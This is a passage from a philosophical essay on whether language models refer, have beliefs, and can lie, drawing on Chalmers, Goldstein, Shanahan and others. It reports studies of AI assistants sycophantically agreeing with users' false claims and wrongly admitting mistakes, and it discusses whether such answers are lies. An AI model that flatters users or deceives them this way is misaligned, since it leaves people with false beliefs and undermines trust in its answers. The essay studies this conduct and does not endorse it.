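- *The designers.* A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has thought of, because its maker intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But two teams might build identical models, one for conversation and the other for measuring the probability of sentences. It would be odd if only one model's invented names referred to anything.
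- *The person who wrote the request.* The request might have come from a program that produces random text.
- *The reader.* If a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before rain, a listener could learn about the weather from it, but the frog wouldn't be using an English word.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* combines parts of these approaches. It denies that a model's names belong to human chains of naming, but argues that the model's sentences can still be true or false. It connects their truth or falsity to the intentions behind the model's design.

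Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation is that the model intended the invented name to refer to Robespierre. They count this as some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, though they also have some sympathy for people who would deny that the invented names refer. But much of the description also fits Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and went to the guillotine on the same day. If the model had settled on one of them before it wrote the name, that could explain why the name refers to him; otherwise, the name may have no determinate reference.

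### What would it take for a model to have beliefs?

In their paper on what ChatGPT wants, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend objective interpretationism, the view that a system believes whatever the best explanation of its behaviour attributes to it. In a comment on a Substack post by pauldfr, Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates. We accept that plates exist, and don't treat them as mere "as if" objects, because the best theory of geology includes them. Similarly, if the best theory of a system's behaviour includes beliefs, the system really has them. Goldstein doesn't require the system to contain a structured internal representation of each belief.

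The blog's author replied that we infer that plates exist because they *cause* earthquakes and other events. This is a fair distinction, since geologists expect to find a plate under the ground, whereas Goldstein allows that researchers might find nothing in the network that corresponds to a particular belief. He would have to say, as Dennett did, that a pattern in behaviour can be real without a matching internal part. His view therefore also faces the problem of Ned Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a list.

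Lederman and Mahowald judge explanations by how accurate they are, how many situations they cover and how easily they yield predictions. Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history. It will probably say that Lu reads French and holds office hours. We could in principle derive these answers from the training text and the weights, but it is much easier to predict them by supposing that the model believes what we told it and has some general beliefs about professors. With ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, we can predict behaviour, including mistakes, better by supposing that it looks up stock replies than by supposing that it has beliefs, even though someone might take it for a believer after an hour's conversation.

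David Chalmers leaves open whether a language model has real beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that the systems people talk to have at least quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that Paris is in France if interpreting it as believing this lets us make sense of its behaviour and predict it in a wide range of cases. An interpretationist will say quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness can deny this and still use the term "quasi-belief".

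Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA could have a quasi-desire to learn more about the person it is talking to, though ELIZA seems to differ in kind from a language model. Chalmers can reply that attributing this desire to ELIZA predicts very little. Congdon also thinks that philosophers must eventually decide whether a quasi-belief is a real belief. They must if they want to know what belief is, but a researcher who only wants to predict what a model will do can postpone that decision.

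Cappelen and Dever see no need for the prefix. They now argue that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and knowledge in the full sense, and they reject arguments that having these requires a body or the capacity for pleasure.

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns that words like "believes" and "knows" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. He recommends repeatedly reminding ourselves how the systems work. If we ask a model who first walked on the Moon and it answers "Neil Armstrong", it has computed which words are likely to follow ours in the kind of text it learned from. This reminder is useful, but it doesn't show that the model has no beliefs, because a description of the neurons that produce a person's answer wouldn't mention beliefs either.

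In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita (2026) thinks interpretationism attributes beliefs to too many things. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's movements by saying it wants to clean the flat, but he doesn't think this describes what is really happening. He isn't satisfied with quasi-beliefs either, because he thinks explanations that use them are psychological in name only. He suggests using what he calls cognitive graphs to describe a model's states without psychological terms. The graph for a state similar to belief connects a question to the model's stored information, and then to an answer with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1.

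The vacuum cleaner isn't a strong counterexample, since a description of its program would probably predict its movements better. The graphs don't imply that a model has human psychology. But to draw one, we need to know which question the model is answering and what its answer means, which already requires an account of content.

### Who is the believer?

If a language model has beliefs, they might belong to the model itself, the computer running it, a single conversation or a character in that conversation. One set of weights can serve millions of conversations at once, and different machines may handle successive parts of the same conversation. Chalmers therefore thinks the system we talk to is a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory. Goldstein agrees that each conversation is a separate agent, and thinks it is a mistake to look for one set of beliefs belonging to the whole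 model. Baggio and Murphy suggest that the characters a model simulates might be better candidates than the model itself for membership in our linguistic community.

This helps explain how a model can defend opposite opinions to different users. We needn't say that it contradicts itself, any more than two people do when they disagree. But a model answers most questions about simple facts the same way in every conversation. If a million conversations all yield the answer that Paris is in France, they agree because they share the same weights, and treating this as a million separate beliefs leaves that out. Chalmers's suggestion that weights encode standing attitudes fits these cases better. An interpretationist could attribute stable beliefs to the model and passing ones to the conversation, since both help explain what the model writes.

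### When no attribution seems to fit

Friedman and Duede describe four conditions on belief. A system's beliefs should mostly be true, fit together, appear across different subjects and guide what the system does. Language models sometimes fail these conditions in ways that people rarely do. These failures mainly test the views that attribute beliefs to language models, since DeVita would attribute none and Shanahan is wary of attributing any. Chalmers can accept the interpretationist's verdict in each case, but apply it to quasi-beliefs rather than beliefs.

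Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that several AI assistants changed their answers to suit the user. When users challenged its answers, Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of the questions. Suppose a user says he is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a model that normally answers "Canberra" agrees with him. The model may still believe that Canberra is the capital but want to please him, it may have changed its mind, or it may have no belief about the capital in this conversation.

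We could choose between these explanations by asking the model for something that depends on the answer, such as directions from the airport to the national parliament. Suppose it has agreed with 80 users that Sydney is the capital. If it then sends 75 of them to Canberra, the first explanation predicts this best. An interpretationist would therefore say that the model determinately believes that Canberra is the capital. If it sends 75 of them to Sydney, it seems to have adopted the user's belief for the rest of the conversation, and there is a different believer for each conversation. If it sends about half to each city and nothing explains which users it sends where, there may be no determinate belief. Cappelen and Dever could accept the same three possibilities, since people also flatter, change their minds and waver.

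Role-play is harder to interpret. In a 2023 paper on role-play, Shanahan and colleagues discuss a game in which a model says it has thought of an object and the player tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits its answers. If we regenerate that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. An honest human would have had one object in mind all along, but the model had apparently not settled on any.

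An interpretationist can therefore say that the model had no determinate belief about which object it had chosen, though each of its answers narrowed the possibilities. Determinacy could also come in degrees. If the model named a mouse in 97 of 100 reruns, it would be a much better explanation that it had already settled on a mouse. The same test could show whether GPT-4 had settled on Robespierre when it wrote "Marion Starlight".

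A model can also play someone with definite beliefs, such as an ancient astronomer who thinks the Earth stands still. If it drops the role as soon as the user asks for the modern view, the best explanation is probably that one believer was pretending. If it stays in character whatever the user says, there is more reason to treat the astronomer as the believer in that conversation. Shanahan and colleagues describe the model as playing a character who has beliefs, so on their account the model needn't share them. A conversation may contain several characters, which is a problem for the proposal that each conversation is exactly one agent.

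The third failure concerns facts that a model can state in only one direction. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often failed when asked who her son is. Across such questions, it named the parent correctly 79% of the time and the child 33% of the time. They also trained other models on statements about invented people that always put the name before the description. Given the description, these models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

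This is awkward for anyone who attributes a belief to the model, because whoever believes that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother should also believe that he is her child. Frege's test doesn't separate the two thoughts, since someone who understands both statements can hardly accept one and doubt the other. But people also have trouble recalling things in an unusual order. Many can name a country's capital more easily than they can name the country from its capital. Berglund and colleagues found that models could draw the reverse conclusion when the original statement was in the prompt, which suggests that they understand how the two statements are related.

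An interpretationist can say that GPT-4 believes that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother but can use this belief to answer only some questions. That seems better than denying that it has any belief about them, which would make many correct answers hard to explain. For the models that never produced the right name, it may be more accurate to attribute only an ability to complete certain sentences. Cappelen and Dever could also treat the failure as one of recall. DeVita's graphs would record only that one question leads to the right answer and the other doesn't.

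Later work has reduced the problem. Olga Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions, reversing the word order but keeping names intact. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2025) used a model to infer further statements from the training text, then added them to it. A model that writes out its reasoning could also list famous actors and recall each one's mother until it finds Pfeiffer. Whether a model has the belief may therefore depend on how it was trained and how much reasoning we allow it before it answers.

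### When is a false answer a lie?

To lie, on a common definition, is to assert something you believe to be false in order to make someone else believe it. Suppose a model tells one user that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but answers "Canberra" when another user asks without giving an opinion. Researchers who accepted different views would draw different conclusions about the false answer:

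| View | Was it a lie? |
|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No, because the model asserted nothing. |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | If the words refer, the answer is false, but this doesn't settle whether it is a lie. |
| Goldstein and Lederman | Yes, if the best explanation of this conversation includes a belief in Canberra and an intention to mislead. |
| Chalmers | It may be a quasi-lie, and it is a further question whether it is a real one. |
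| Cappelen and Dever | It may be a lie in the same sense as a person's. |
| Shanahan | The model may be playing a character who lies. |
| DeVita | No, it is a false output, and we should describe it without psychological terms. |

If each conversation is a separate believer, the answer "Canberra" came from a different believer, so it doesn't prove that the first answer was a lie, though it is still good evidence because both conversations use the same weights. Researchers can get better evidence by copying the first conversation up to just before the user gives his opinion, then asking for the capital. If the model answers "Canberra", it presumably had the right answer just before it agreed with him. A probe might show whether the model still marked "Canberra" as true afterwards, as long as the probe detects truth and not just what most people say.

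A lie also requires an intention to mislead. Goldstein and Levinstein found suggestive but not decisive evidence that ChatGPT has stable dispositions to act on goals. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that false answers from ChatGPT are better described as "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for the truth. An interpretationist can treat their claim as another hypothesis about the model. It predicts that the model will agree with users whether they are right or wrong, and that it won't adjust its later answers to fit a false one.

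The rival views agree about much of what matters to the user. They all allow that he may end up with a false belief about Australia, and that the model's agreement gives him little reason for confidence. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that people can gain knowledge by treating a model's sentences as meaningful. A developer who wants the model to stop agreeing with false claims can measure how often it does so and retrain it without deciding whether it has beliefs. But a researcher who wants to report how often a model lies has to choose between the views, because on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view a model never lies, however it behaves.
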